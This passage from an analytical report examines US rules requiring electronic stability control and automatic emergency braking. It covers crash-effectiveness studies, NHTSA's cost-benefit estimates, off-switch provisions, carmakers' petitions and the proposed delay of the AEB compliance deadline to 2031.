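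The phase-in began on 1 September 2008. Each large manufacturer had to equip 55% of its light vehicles in the first year, 75% in the second and 95% in the third, then all of them from 1 September 2011, the start of model year 2012. NHTSA had originally proposed 30%, 60% and 90%, but it tightened the schedule after seeing that most manufacturers could meet the first two years' targets without changing their plans.

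### The forecast and the lives saved

NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017) gives a total of about 7,000 lives saved over the five years, with the annual number rising from 896 in 2011 to 1,949 in 2015. It calculates these figures from the deaths that still occurred. In 2015, 1,411 people died in single-vehicle crashes of the kind the estimate covers, in cars with ESC as standard. If ESC prevents 37.8% of such deaths, those 1,411 are the remaining 62.2%. Without ESC there would have been about 2,268 deaths, so the system saved about 857 people in cars. The same calculation for light trucks gives another 1,091.

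The 2015 total is much lower than the forecast of 5,300 to 9,600, but the forecast was for a time when every vehicle had ESC, and in 2014 fewer than half did. About 9,800 people died in the relevant crashes in 2015, including some 7,500 in vehicles that did not have ESC as standard. If all of those vehicles had had ESC and it had prevented 38% to 56% of the deaths, it would have saved roughly another 2,800 to 4,200 people, for a total of about 4,800 to 6,200. This estimate is slightly too high because some of those vehicles had ESC as an option, but it also leaves out any lives saved in crashes between vehicles. The lower end of the forecast therefore looks reasonable, but the upper end was probably too optimistic.

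It is harder to say how many of these lives the rule itself saved. In 2006, manufacturers were planning to put ESC in 65% of new cars and 77% of new light trucks by model year 2011, and the actual shares that year were 92% and 94%. But those plans were already changing before the rule was proposed. Five days before NHTSA published its proposal, Ford announced that all its light vehicles would have the system by model year 2010. The rule probably helped buyers of cheaper cars most, since only a quarter of new cars had ESC in model year 2008.

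The effect of electronic stability control was slow to appear in national statistics because Americans keep their cars for many years. *The Effect of ESC on Passenger Vehicle Rollover Fatality Trends* (Sivinski, 2014) found no significant fall in rollover deaths as a share of all traffic deaths, but an obvious decline among newer vehicles in the kinds of rollover the system is meant to prevent.

### Why so few people objected

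Nearly all manufacturers, suppliers and safety groups supported the rule, but they argued about its tests, its timetable and whether it should require more advanced features. Some of the eight individuals who sent comments objected to the cost or thought the technology was too new. A few worried that it might "wrest vehicle control from the driver" at a critical moment.

Electronic stability control (ESC) can apply brakes the driver has not asked for and cut engine power while the driver's foot is on the accelerator, so a law requiring it is an override mandate. But it does these things to make the car go where the driver is steering, so the driver has little reason to resent it. Automatic emergency braking has to judge whether the driver has failed to notice a danger, while ESC needs only the driver's steering and measurements of the car's own motion. ESC therefore has fewer ways to go wrong,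 though the supplier Delphi warned that major modifications to a vehicle could cause unwanted braking.

The economics also favored the rule. Manufacturers had already developed ESC and were selling it, and because the rule applied to everyone, none would lose buyers to a cheaper rival without it. Suppliers stood to sell more of it. The strongest complaint from business came from the trade association for aftermarket parts, which feared that its members' products might interfere with ESC. NHTSA replied that it knew of no significant problems in the millions of vehicles that already had ESC.

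Kahane wrote that electronic stability control acts so quickly and discreetly that drivers are often unaware it has prevented a loss of control. NHTSA decided not to require a signal that the system is acting. In simulator tests, a flashing light made drivers look at the dashboard more often, and about twice as many drivers ran off the road when they heard a sound as when they saw a light or had no signal. NHTSA discouraged the sound but did not consider one study enough to ban it. Having no signal is probably safer during a skid, but it also means that many drivers never learn how close they came to crashing.

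### The off switch

The rule allows carmakers to include a switch that turns ESC off or weakens it, but does not require one. The system must come back on the next time the car starts, and a warning light must stay lit while it is off. The main exception is for some low-speed, off-road settings that the driver selects with a mechanical lever, since the car cannot reset these by itself.

NHTSA allowed an off switch partly because the system can be a hindrance. The computer calculates speed from the wheels, so if a car stuck in deep snow spins its wheels fast enough, the computer may intervene as if the car were moving, which makes it harder to get out. Drivers may also want to turn the system off when using snow chains or driving on a racetrack. The agency also expected that, without a switch, some people would find a way to disable the system permanently, whereas a temporary switch would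 turn it off for one journey at most. By contrast, NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking generally bans an off switch.

Safety groups accepted the argument about snow but not the one about enjoyment. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety wanted to require drivers to hold the switch down for a long time or press it in a sequence. Consumers Union proposed that the system come back on at 25 mph, in case a driver who had gotten out of the snow forgot about it. NHTSA rejected this proposal because it would frustrate people who drive for sport, who might then disconnect the system permanently.

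For ordinary family cars, which are seldom driven on a racetrack, Consumers Union had the better argument. NHTSA did not estimate how many people would disconnect the system or how many would leave it off by accident. It expected many manufacturers to make the system come back on by itself in family cars anyway, and left the choice to them. NHTSA also confirmed that the rule allowed manufacturers to override the switch, as Honda already did in some situations, such as when a tyre was low on pressure.

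## The evidence for automatic emergency braking and the 2024 US rule

Because of the stability control rule, every new American car has brakes that a computer can apply. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) combines those brakes with sensors that scan the road ahead. It brakes if the driver has not reacted to an imminent collision, or adds force if the driver is braking too gently. About 90% of new cars and light trucks already had some form of AEB by 2022, so NHTSA's 2024 rule mainly sets how well the system has to work.

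### From the sensors to the brakes

Most systems use a camera, a radar or both. Radar measures an object's distance and how fast the gap is closing, and it does not depend on light. A camera is better at distinguishing a pedestrian from a signpost, but it works less well in the dark. A computer tracks each object and predicts whether it will be in the car's path.

The computer then calculates the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 50 mph (22.4 metres per second) towards a stationary van 65 metres away has a time to collision of 2.9 seconds. If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, it stops in about 31 metres. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels another 34 metres before braking, for a total of 65 metres. If the warning comes any later than this, the driver cannot stop in time.

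If the driver does nothing, the computer can start braking as late as 31 metres from the van, with 1.4 seconds left, and still stop the car, provided the brakes act at once. A driver who looks up at that moment and needs 1.5 seconds to react will hit the van without braking. AEB can also make a crash less severe when it brakes too late to prevent it. If the computer starts braking 20 metres from the van, the car will hit it at about 30 mph, with a little over a third of its original energy.

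A moving vehicle ahead is easier to avoid than a stationary one. If the van is travelling at 30 mph, the car only has to slow by 20 mph, and the gap shrinks by 5 metres as it brakes.

At higher speeds it is harder to decide when the computer should brake, because the driver may still be able to steer around the van. Moving two metres sideways takes about 0.9 seconds if the tyres can provide 5 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration. At 20 mph, the last moment for braking is about 0.6 seconds before impact, so the computer can wait until it is too late to swerve and still stop in time. At 50 mph, the last moment for braking is 1.4 seconds before impact, when the driver still has half a second to start changing lanes. If the computer brakes then, it will sometimes interrupt a driver who was in control, but if it waits, it may hit the van at speed.

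NHTSA uses "AEB" for a package of three functions: a forward collision warning, braking when the driver does not respond, and extra force when the driver brakes too little. Only the last two override the driver.

### What the rear-end crash studies found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, estimated in 2020 that AEB halved the rate at which vehicles rear-ended others. F&I and Showroom's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say* describes an IIHS study that found a slightly smaller reduction, 43%, for pickups. The study used police reports from 25 states between 2017 and 2020 and counted crashes per registered vehicle per year.

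A much larger study is PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). PARTS is a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA share data and the non-profit MITRE Corporation analyzes it. Nine carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE matched these with police reports from 16 states and found 7.7 million of the vehicles in crashes.

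PARTS did not know how far people had driven each car, so, like the stability control studies, it used a control group of crashes. It chose crashes in which the car was hit from behind, because their number depends on how much the car is on the road but should depend little on whether it can brake by itself. PARTS also adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the weather, the speed limit, the type of vehicle and other factors.

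| Rear-end crashes | Reduction with AEB | 95% confidence interval | 2015–2017 models | 2021–2023 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% | 45.5% | 51.6% |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% | 49.1% | 58.5% |
| Fatal or serious injury | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% | 36.1% | 44.3% |

AEB improved modestly between the oldest and newest models. For every 100 rear-end crashes expected without AEB, cars with older systems had about 54 and cars with newer systems about 48, a fall of 11%. The samples of fatal and serious crashes are too small to be confident that newer systems are better at preventing them.

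AEB also seems less effective against the worst crashes than against minor ones. PARTS suggests this is because the worst crashes often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers. It tried to analyse deaths separately, but there were too few for a stable result. This gap is important because preventing deaths accounts for nearly half of the value NHTSA places on its rule.

### What could distort the results

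Newer cars have fewer crashes for many reasons, and nearly all of them have AEB, so there are few similar cars without it to compare them with. For model years 2020 and later, PARTS subtracted an estimate of the general improvement in newer cars from its results. Its figures for those years therefore depend partly on how accurate that estimate is.

The choice of control group could also bias the estimate. If cars that brake hard by themselves get hit from behind more often, the control count rises and the estimate overstates AEB's benefit. For example, if AEB increased those crashes by 10%, the true reduction in rear-end striking crashes would be about 44% instead of 49%. AEB would have to nearly double those crashes to explain the whole result. PARTS cites research using miles travelled that supports its choice of control.

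The estimates may understate the effect of a working system, because the carmakers' records show whether a car left the factory with AEB, not whether the system was on when the car crashed.

It is harder to tell how much of the benefit comes from overriding the driver. Every car with AEB in the study also had a forward collision warning, and too few newer cars had only the warning for PARTS to analyse them separately. Some of the 49% must come from drivers who heard the warning and braked themselves. The study is good evidence for the combination of warning and automatic braking that the law requires, but it cannot show how much less effective a law requiring only the warning would have been.

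CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) reports that AEB reduced injury crashes by 57% in General Motors vehicles from 2020 to 2024. General Motors and the University of Michigan based this estimate on more than 700,000 police-reported crashes. It is close to the PARTS estimate for newer cars, but the confirmation is only partly independent, because General Motors supplied data to PARTS and researchers from the same Michigan institute contributed to the PARTS study.

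PARTS also found smaller crash reductions for older drivers, in bad weather and for large pickups. An earlier edition, PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), found that among vehicles with AEB, rear-end crashes were about 4% less frequent for each 1,000 pounds less a vehicle weighed. Like stability control, AEB cannot increase tire grip. In PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, which was designed to identify weaknesses rather than measure overall effectiveness, cars with AEB made up an unusually large share of the striking cars in crashes on curves and winter roads.

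### Pedestrians, and the problem of darkness

Pedestrians are harder to protect because they are small, can change direction quickly and may step out from behind a parked car. They also make up a growing share of American road deaths. The number of pedestrians killed rose from 4,302 in 2010 to 6,272 in 2019, while total road deaths rose by a much smaller percentage.

In IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), Jessica Cicchino, the institute's head of research, reported on nearly 1,500 police-reported pedestrian crashes involving cars from model years 2017 to 2020. She compared identical models with and without pedestrian AEB and found that the system reduced the crash rate by 27%. For about 650 of the crashes, she also knew the lighting, the speed limit and whether the car was turning. The system reduced the odds of a crash by 32% in daylight and 33% under artificial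 light. It made no difference at night on unlit roads, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning.

*Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* used models on which the system was optional. People who pay extra for a safety feature may be more careful drivers, which would exaggerate its effect. But careful drivers should also have fewer crashes in the dark, where the paper found no difference between cars with and without the system. This suggests that driver care was not the main explanation. The evidence is limited, because 650 crashes is a small sample once split by lighting.

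PARTS found a much smaller effect, a reduction of 8.5% (95% confidence interval 3.6% to 13.2%), in a sample of about 17,000 crashes. For fatal and serious crashes the reduction was 10% (1.5% to 17.8%). Part of the gap may be because PARTS counted cyclists and people on scooters, whom some systems detect less well. PARTS had more than ten times as many crashes as Cicchino, but Cicchino compared more closely matched cars. Pedestrian AEB almost certainly helps, though it may reduce crashes by far less than 27%.

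IIHS also tested eight small SUVs on a dark track. The Volkswagen Taos, the only one that relied on radar alone, did about as well as it had in daylight, when it was the worst of the eight. The two best in the dark combined a camera with radar, but three others with both did no better than the two with only cameras, so the type of sensor is a poor guide to performance. Good headlights did not guarantee a good result either. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reported that the clothing people wear to be seen by drivers may hide them from some systems.

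More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022). In it, the institute announced that it had petitioned NHTSA for this requirement.

### From ratings to a pledge to a law

NHTSA began researching automatic braking in the 1990s and at first relied on buyers' choices to get the technology into cars. Its New Car Assessment Program, which publishes safety ratings, recommended forward collision warning from model year 2011 and AEB from model year 2018.

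In March 2016, NHTSA and IIHS announced a voluntary commitment by 20 manufacturers, which made more than 99% of the light vehicles sold in the United States. Each promised to put AEB in at least 95% of its vehicles, first for those rated at up to 8,500 pounds and then for all those up to 10,000 pounds. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2 December 2026) reports that Stellantis, the last company still working towards the second target, has met it.

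The commitment required only that a car slow by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. A car that braked from 25 mph to 15 mph and then hit the target would pass. Many current cars do far better than this minimum.

In a November 2021 infrastructure law, Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to require forward collision warning and AEB in all new passenger vehicles. NHTSA published a proposal in June 2023 and received more than 1,000 comments. The final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, appeared on 9 May 2024 and created FMVSS No. 127.

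NHTSA considered a rule that covered only vehicles ahead, and another that covered pedestrians only in daylight. It also considered a stricter rule that would have tested whether a turning car could avoid a pedestrian, and assumed that vehicles would need two more cameras to comply. It chose to require pedestrian protection in daylight and darkness, which addresses the weakness in the dark that Cicchino found, but did not require it in turns, where Cicchino also found a weakness.

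### What FMVSS No. 127 requires

The standard covers cars, SUVs, pickups, vans and small buses rated at up to 10,000 pounds. In tests with a stationary, slow-moving or braking vehicle ahead, the car must avoid contact at speeds up to 62 mph when the driver brakes too gently and up to 50 mph when the driver does not brake at all. A car travelling at 62 mph needs about 48 metres to stop if it decelerates at 8 metres per second squared, so the system must reliably detect the danger from roughly that far away.

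On the road, the system has to work across a wider range of speeds than in the tests. When a collision is imminent, it must warn the driver and brake at speeds from about 6 mph up to 90 mph for another vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. Above the test speeds, it has to brake but does not have to prevent the collision.

The pedestrian tests use a mannequin of an average-sized man in daylight and in the dark, and one of a child of six or seven in daylight only. Mannequins that cross the road have moving legs because the motion affects the radar echo. The rule allows skin colours from very light to very dark, and every mannequin wears a black shirt and blue trousers. NHTSA rejected suggestions to heat the mannequins, which would have helped thermal cameras, because it lacked the research to write a test.

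Manufacturers must also show in two tests that the car does not brake hard for harmless objects, and must fit a warning light that comes on when AEB is not working. The rule bans a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, with an exception for law enforcement, but it allows a towing mode to disable AEB as a side effect.

Unlike the stability control standard, which partly specified the equipment, the automatic braking rule leaves the design to the manufacturer. One company might use better sensors to start braking earlier, while another might use stronger brakes or brighter headlights. NHTSA proposed giving manufacturers three years to meet most of the requirements and four to meet the rest, then set a single deadline of September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. It has since proposed moving the main deadline to 2031.

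### Why NHTSA did not leave it to carmakers

By the time of the final rule, carmakers were already fitting AEB to nearly every vehicle they sold. NHTSA's main objection was that the commitment's tests stop at 25 mph, so these systems did not have to work at higher speeds, where the vast majority of deaths, injuries and damage in the crashes it wanted to address happen.

Ratings had not been enough, since only about 65% of new vehicles met the AEB tests in NHTSA's programme. The agency had seen the same with stability control and rear visibility, which reached only about 70% of vehicles while they depended on ratings. NHTSA also argued that the technology had matured. Many cars from model years 2019 and 2020 had repeatedly avoided contact in its tests, even at higher speeds than its existing procedures used.

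NHTSA also doubted that buyers would reward a system that protects people outside the car. The worry was reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. When IIHS made a good pedestrian rating a condition of its safety awards in 2019, pedestrian AEB was available on three in five of the vehicles it tested, and one in five earned the top rating. Two years later, it was available on nearly nine in ten, and almost half of the systems earned the top rating. *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Continue to Expand, New Report Shows* (Business Wire, 2024) lists pedestrian AEB among the features that had reached 91% to 94% of new vehicles.

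Ratings can evidently get pedestrian AEB into cars and improve it. But carmakers design for the test, which in those years took place in daylight. IIHS added a night-time test later, and CBT News' *NHTSA delays 5-Star Safety Ratings, new crash prevention rules until 2027* reported that the government's ratings would not include pedestrian AEB until model year 2027. A mandate also reaches manufacturers that are content with a poor rating. Since most buyers would have had some version of AEB anyway, the case for this rule depends on how much it improves AEB.

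### How the costs and benefits fit together

NHTSA expects the rule to prevent 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries over the lifetimes of the new vehicles produced in one year. Once the whole fleet complies, the rule should prevent about the same number each year. The table shows how the agency converted these estimates into 2020 dollars.

| Severity | Prevented in rear-end crashes | Prevented among pedestrians | Value of preventing one | Total value |
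|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | 18,449 | 2,089 | $66,071 | $1.36 billion |
| Moderate injury | 2,575 | 401 | $504,776 | $1.50 billion |
| Serious injury | 536 | 153 | $2,172,806 | $1.50 billion |
| Severe injury | 71 | 23 | $3,825,873 | $0.36 billion |
| Critical injury | 18 | 6 | $6,414,626 | $0.15 billion |
| Death | 124 | 238 | $11,937,313 | $4.32 billion |
| All | | | | $9.19 billion |

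Pedestrians account for two-thirds of the lives but only about 40% of the total value, because rear-end crashes injure so many more people.

Carmakers pay when they build a car, while the benefits are spread over the years that people drive it. Discounting reduces the benefits to $7.61 billion at 3% a year and $6.18 billion at 7%. The annual cost is $354 million, so the benefits are about 21 times the cost at the 3% rate and 17 times at the 7% rate. The ratio for positive train control is almost the reverse.

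NHTSA also expressed the result as a cost per "equivalent life saved". Dividing $9.19 billion by the value of one death gives about 770 equivalent lives, of which 362 are actual deaths and the rest are injuries converted at the values in the table. Discounting cuts this to about 638 at 3% and 517 at 7%. Dividing $354 million by those numbers gives $0.55 million and $0.68 million per equivalent life, far below the $11.6 million at which the Department of Transportation then valued a statistical life. (The slightly higher figure for a death in the table presumably includes other costs, such as medical care.)

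### Which assumptions carry the result

The low cost depends on NHTSA's assumption that every car would have AEB even without the rule, so manufacturers would only have to improve it. Better software for all new vehicles accounts for $282 million. The other $72 million pays for adding radar to the 5% of vehicles that NHTSA thought would need it. NHTSA based that share on the number of single-camera systems in its tests and ratings data, and on a discussion with Bosch, a large supplier.

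The agency extended the deadline partly because most vehicles on sale did not meet the whole standard and redesigning them outside the normal product cycle would be expensive. Carmakers also told NHTSA that some vehicles would need new electronics as well as new software. The 5% figure could therefore be much too low. But if every vehicle needed the extra radar, the annual cost would rise to about $1.7 billion, and the benefits at the 7% discount rate would still be 3.6 times the cost.

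The forecast of lives saved is less certain. Between 2016 and 2019, the rear-end crashes that the rule addresses killed an average of 394 people a year. In the PARTS study, existing AEB prevented 42% of fatal and serious crashes combined. If it prevents the same share of these deaths, about 230 a year would remain. To save another 124 people, the improved systems would have to prevent more than half of the remaining deaths. This is ambitious, especially because 38% of fatal rear-end crashes in 2019 happened on roads with speed limits of 65 mph or more, above the top test speed.

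The relevant pedestrian crashes killed about 2,500 people a year. If a third of them died on unlit roads at night, and AEB became as effective there as Cicchino found it under artificial light, it would save roughly 275 lives, slightly more than NHTSA's estimate of 238. If the 10% reduction that PARTS found for fatal and serious crashes is a better guide, the number would be closer to 85. Traffic also tends to be faster on unlit roads, and the rule does not require AEB to brake for pedestrians when the vehicle is traveling above 45 mph.

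The rule's benefits would exceed its costs even if these forecasts were badly wrong. If the rule did nothing for pedestrians, its other benefits would still be about ten times its cost at the 7% discount rate. However, NHTSA's cost estimate covers only software and hardware, not false activations.

Carmakers might also have improved their systems without a rule, as they did in response to the IIHS ratings. If half of all new vehicles would have met the standard anyway, the rule would account for only about half of the 362 lives saved and about half of the cost, so the ratio of benefits to costs would stay roughly the same.

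## The dispute over the braking rule, and its proposed delay to 2031

Carmakers objected to how well the 2024 rule requires AEB to work. They had little reason to oppose requiring AEB itself, since most new cars already had it. In June 2024 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the trade association for most large carmakers, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. Toyota, Volkswagen and Scuderia Cameron Glickenhaus, a small maker of sports cars, also filed petitions. NHTSA rejected most of their requests that November. Two years later, under a new administration, it proposed moving the compliance deadline from September 2029 to September 2031.

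### Avoiding contact at high speed

A car fails the rule's tests, which run at up to 62 mph, if it touches the vehicle or mannequin ahead. The Alliance argued that NHTSA had not shown this to be practicable. No vehicle in the agency's 2020 research met all the requirements. Of the 2023 models it tested, only one avoided contact at every speed and in every scenario, though not on every run of the hardest test. The Alliance also objected to a test in which two vehicles are travelling at 50 mph, as little as 12 metres (about half a second) apart, when the one in front brakes.

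NHTSA replied that the successful car cost less than the market average and that its maker had not designed it to meet the rule. The agency also cited IIHS tests at 43.5 mph, in which the share of vehicles that avoided the target on every run rose from 10% to 56% between model years 2023 and 2024. NHTSA can legally write standards that force companies to develop better technology, so it did not need to find a car that already met every requirement.

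That progress was fast, but it was made at a lower speed than the rule requires. A vehicle needs about a third more distance to stop from 50 mph than from 43.5 mph, and about twice as much to stop from 62 mph.

The Alliance wanted NHTSA to allow contact at up to 6.2 mph. For a car braking at 8 metres per second squared, this would have added only about half a metre of leeway. The Alliance also pointed out that three vehicles in NHTSA's research had varied by at least 0.15 seconds in when they began to brake. Those tests were at 10 to 25 mph, but at 50 mph the same delay would use up 3.4 metres, far more than that leeway. A car that began braking 0.15 seconds too late at that speed would hit the target at about 16 mph.

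Petitioners also made a request that would have made more difference, which was to let a car pass if it avoided contact in, say, five runs out of seven, since the federal standard for ordinary brakes allows repeated attempts. A car that avoids contact 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of passing 20 different tests if it gets one run at each, and about a 93% chance if it needs five successes out of seven in each. NHTSA refused this too, saying that each manufacturer controls how much its cars vary and that every car sold has to meet the minimum.

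NHTSA gave good reasons to think carmakers could build a car that usually passes the rule's tests. It had less evidence that they could build millions of cars that pass on the first run every time, which is closer to what the rule demands. To be confident of that, a carmaker has to leave a safety margin, most obviously by making its cars brake earlier.

### Braking when there is no danger

The earlier a system has to brake, the less reliably it can predict a collision. Carmakers warned that the no-contact requirement would therefore cause more false activations, and that drivers would rear-end cars that had braked unnecessarily.

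The danger of a false activation depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose two cars are travelling at 65 mph, one second (29 metres) apart, and the one in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes equally hard for equally long. The gap shrinks by the speed the front car has lost multiplied by the reaction time. If the front car releases its brakes after one second, it has lost 8 metres per second, and the gap shrinks by 12 metres to 17. If it brakes for two and a half seconds, the cars collide. (A following car with AEB of its own would react faster, so this danger should fall as more cars have it.)

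The standard includes two tests for false activation, one in which the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks and one in which it drives between two parked cars. The system must not add more than about a quarter of a g of braking in either test. These are reasonable checks for two known causes of false braking, but real roads have many others. For those, NHTSA has to rely mostly on its general power to investigate defects and order recalls.

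In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs after 278 complaints that the vehicles had braked automatically with nothing in the way. Six of the complaints described a collision with minor injuries. In April 2024, the agency moved the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall, and widened it to nearly 3 million vehicles.

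The original complaints amount to about one for every 6,000 vehicles. The true rate of false activations was probably much higher, because most people do not report a harmless jolt to the government. Some of those who complained, though, may have failed to notice a real hazard. Carmakers designed these systems years before the rule, so the Honda case is weak evidence of how often a system built to pass the rule's test at 62 mph would brake by mistake.

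The PARTS study cannot settle the question either, because its method assumes that AEB has little effect on how often a car is hit from behind. But false activations would have to cause a great deal of harm to outweigh the rule's expected benefits. They seem more likely to annoy drivers so much that they want to turn the system off.

### Switching the system off, and overruling it

FMVSS No. 127 bans controls whose sole purpose is to deactivate AEB. It exempts law enforcement vehicles, presumably because police sometimes need to drive close to another vehicle or into it. Carmakers can still build a towing mode that disables AEB if automatic braking would be unsafe with a trailer, and the system may deactivate itself in certain situations. Petitioners asked for a manual off switch and for changes to the automatic deactivation provision, and NHTSA replied that the rule already addressed their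 concerns.

In 2007 the agency allowed an off switch for stability control, partly because it thought some drivers would otherwise disable the system permanently. That argument applies at least as well to AEB, since a driver is much more likely to notice a false activation than a correction by stability control. Without a switch, an annoyed driver might cover the sensor, although the rule requires a warning light if an obstruction keeps the system from working properly.

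Drivers have fewer good reasons to turn off AEB than to turn off stability control. A driver stuck in deep snow knows that stability control is getting in the way, and can turn it off and then on again afterwards. AEB matters most when a driver has failed to notice something, and nobody can predict when that will happen. The ban on turning AEB off is therefore reasonable if false activations are rare. If they are common in some models, owners will have no simple remedy while they wait for a repair.

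The standard requires the system to apply the brakes when a collision is imminent, but it neither requires nor forbids carmakers to let drivers cancel the braking. The tests do not cover driver overrides, because the test driver releases the accelerator after the warning and does not steer around the target. Many current cars stop automatic braking if the driver steers sharply or presses hard on the accelerator, and the standard appears to let carmakers keep that feature.

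Petitioners had asked NHTSA to define "operate" and "imminent", which might have made this clearer. The agency declined because it considered "imminent" plain enough and thought its definition of an AEB system already explained what "operate" means. Carmakers therefore have to decide for themselves how much steering or acceleration shows that the driver is in control and not panicking.

### Cost

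The petitioners also said that NHTSA had not fully considered the cost of complying, but NHTSA replied that it had. It estimated the cost at $354 million a year, which is about $22 per vehicle if carmakers sell 16 million vehicles a year. The benefit NHTSA expects from preventing deaths and injuries is about $390 per vehicle at a 7% discount rate.

Carmakers may well be right that the $22 cost estimate is too low, but the cost could rise a lot before it exceeded the benefits. Their objection is stronger as an argument about timing, because an early deadline would force them to redesign some models outside their normal cycle.

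### From the petitions to the courts

NHTSA changed parts of the rule in its reply, published on 26 November 2024. The table shows how it answered several of the smaller requests.

| Request | NHTSA's answer in November 2024 |
|---|---|
| Correct a pedestrian test that was too hard for very narrow vehicles | Granted |
| Clarify the rules for the warning sound and light | Mostly granted |
| Limit how much testers may drive a car, in case they wear out its parts | Refused, because the tests do not measure durability |
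| Add a test procedure for the light that reports a malfunction | Refused as unnecessary |
| Exempt cars with a manual gearbox | Refused, because many such cars already have AEB |

On 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to office, the Alliance asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule. The new administration soon began to reconsider it. NHTSA (2025) postponed the effective date of the November amendments from 27 January to 20 March but left the 2029 deadline unchanged. According to the law firm Sidley, the agency's "Spring 2025" regulatory agenda included plans to change both the deadline and the tests.

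The court has put the lawsuit on hold. Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that on 23 March 2026 the Department of Transportation told the court it was preparing a proposal to give carmakers two more years for the "challenging aspects of the standard". The Alliance thus won a promise of more time without a ruling on any of its objections.

### The proposal of November 2026

NHTSA announced the proposal on 24 November 2026. Large manufacturers would have until 1 September 2031 to comply, and small ones until 1 September 2032. Until the agency issues a final rule, the existing deadlines of 2029 and 2030 remain in force. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

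NHTSA based its case for delay on early results from tests of 2025 models for its safety ratings programme. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reported that current systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It did not give the number of vehicles that failed or the speeds at which they hit the target. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

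In 2024 the same agency had described the recent trend as significant progress. The two descriptions could both be accurate, since a car that reliably stops from 43.5 mph in daylight may still fail at 50 mph or in the dark. Unsurprisingly, 2025 models fall short of a standard for 2029, because carmakers had settled much of their design before the rule was final and had little reason to meet its hardest tests four years early. To justify a delay, NHTSA would need to show that carmakers cannot fix these failures in time, for example because the necessary sensors are not ready or too many models are between redesigns.

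NHTSA also asked for data on the rule's practicability, false activations, and the safety risks of unexpected braking. It had rejected objections on most of these points in 2024. Asking for data is sensible because the evidence on false activations is poor, but the request also suggests that the agency might weaken the requirements as well as delay them. For now, the proposal would only clarify how far test speeds may vary and add a procedure to check that a car can detect an AEB malfunction. Petitioners had asked for such a procedure in 2024.

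Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety groups, consumer groups and insurers, opposed the proposal on the day it came out. Its president, Cathy Chase, called the delay unnecessary and said the original rule had already given the industry more than five years. In the group's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), she found it remarkable that carmakers could not comply in the three remaining years, given that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. She also urged NHTSA not to weaken the rule's other provisions.

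The 90% figure is weaker evidence than she implied, because a car's AEB can satisfy the carmakers' voluntary commitment and still be far from meeting the standard.

Chase was right that the delay would do harm. NHTSA itself estimates that two years' worth of new vehicles would be involved in about 720 more deaths over their working lives if none met the standard early. Some would meet it early, so the real number would be lower. Carmakers still have some reason to improve their braking systems, because in 2024 IIHS replaced its old test with one that is run at higher speeds and includes a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets.

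NHTSA could also delay only part of the rule, since a single later date would give carmakers more time even on the easy requirements. Its 2023 proposal would have set an earlier deadline for most of the requirements and a later one for the rest. The agency could keep the 2029 deadline for the tests that many cars are already close to passing, and extend it to 2031 for the highest-speed tests and those in the dark. It could also ask for evidence of progress, as Congress did when it gave railroads more time to install positive train control.

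### Heavy trucks

The 2021 infrastructure law also ordered a braking rule for heavy trucks within two years. By July 2026, the government had issued the light-vehicle rule but had not finished the one for trucks. At the same speed, a fully loaded 80,000-pound truck has 20 times the energy of a 4,000-pound car, which is an obvious reason to make trucks brake before a collision.

In 2023, NHTSA and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking companies, published a joint proposal covering vehicles over 10,000 pounds. Vehicles already required to have stability control would have to comply first, starting about three years after a final rule. The proposal would also require AEB and stability control to be on whenever the vehicle is in use. This goes further than the rule for cars, which applies to manufacturers but not to drivers.

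The agencies later decided to revise the proposal and ask for comments again. FCCR's *FMCSA, NHTSA Issue Proposal Requiring Automatic Emergency Braking Tech on CMVs* reported in February 2026 that they planned to publish the new version in March. By the summer, Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging* (2026) gave the target as July. Even if they had met that date and issued a final rule immediately, the three-year wait would have lasted until September 2029.

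### Cars without a brake pedal

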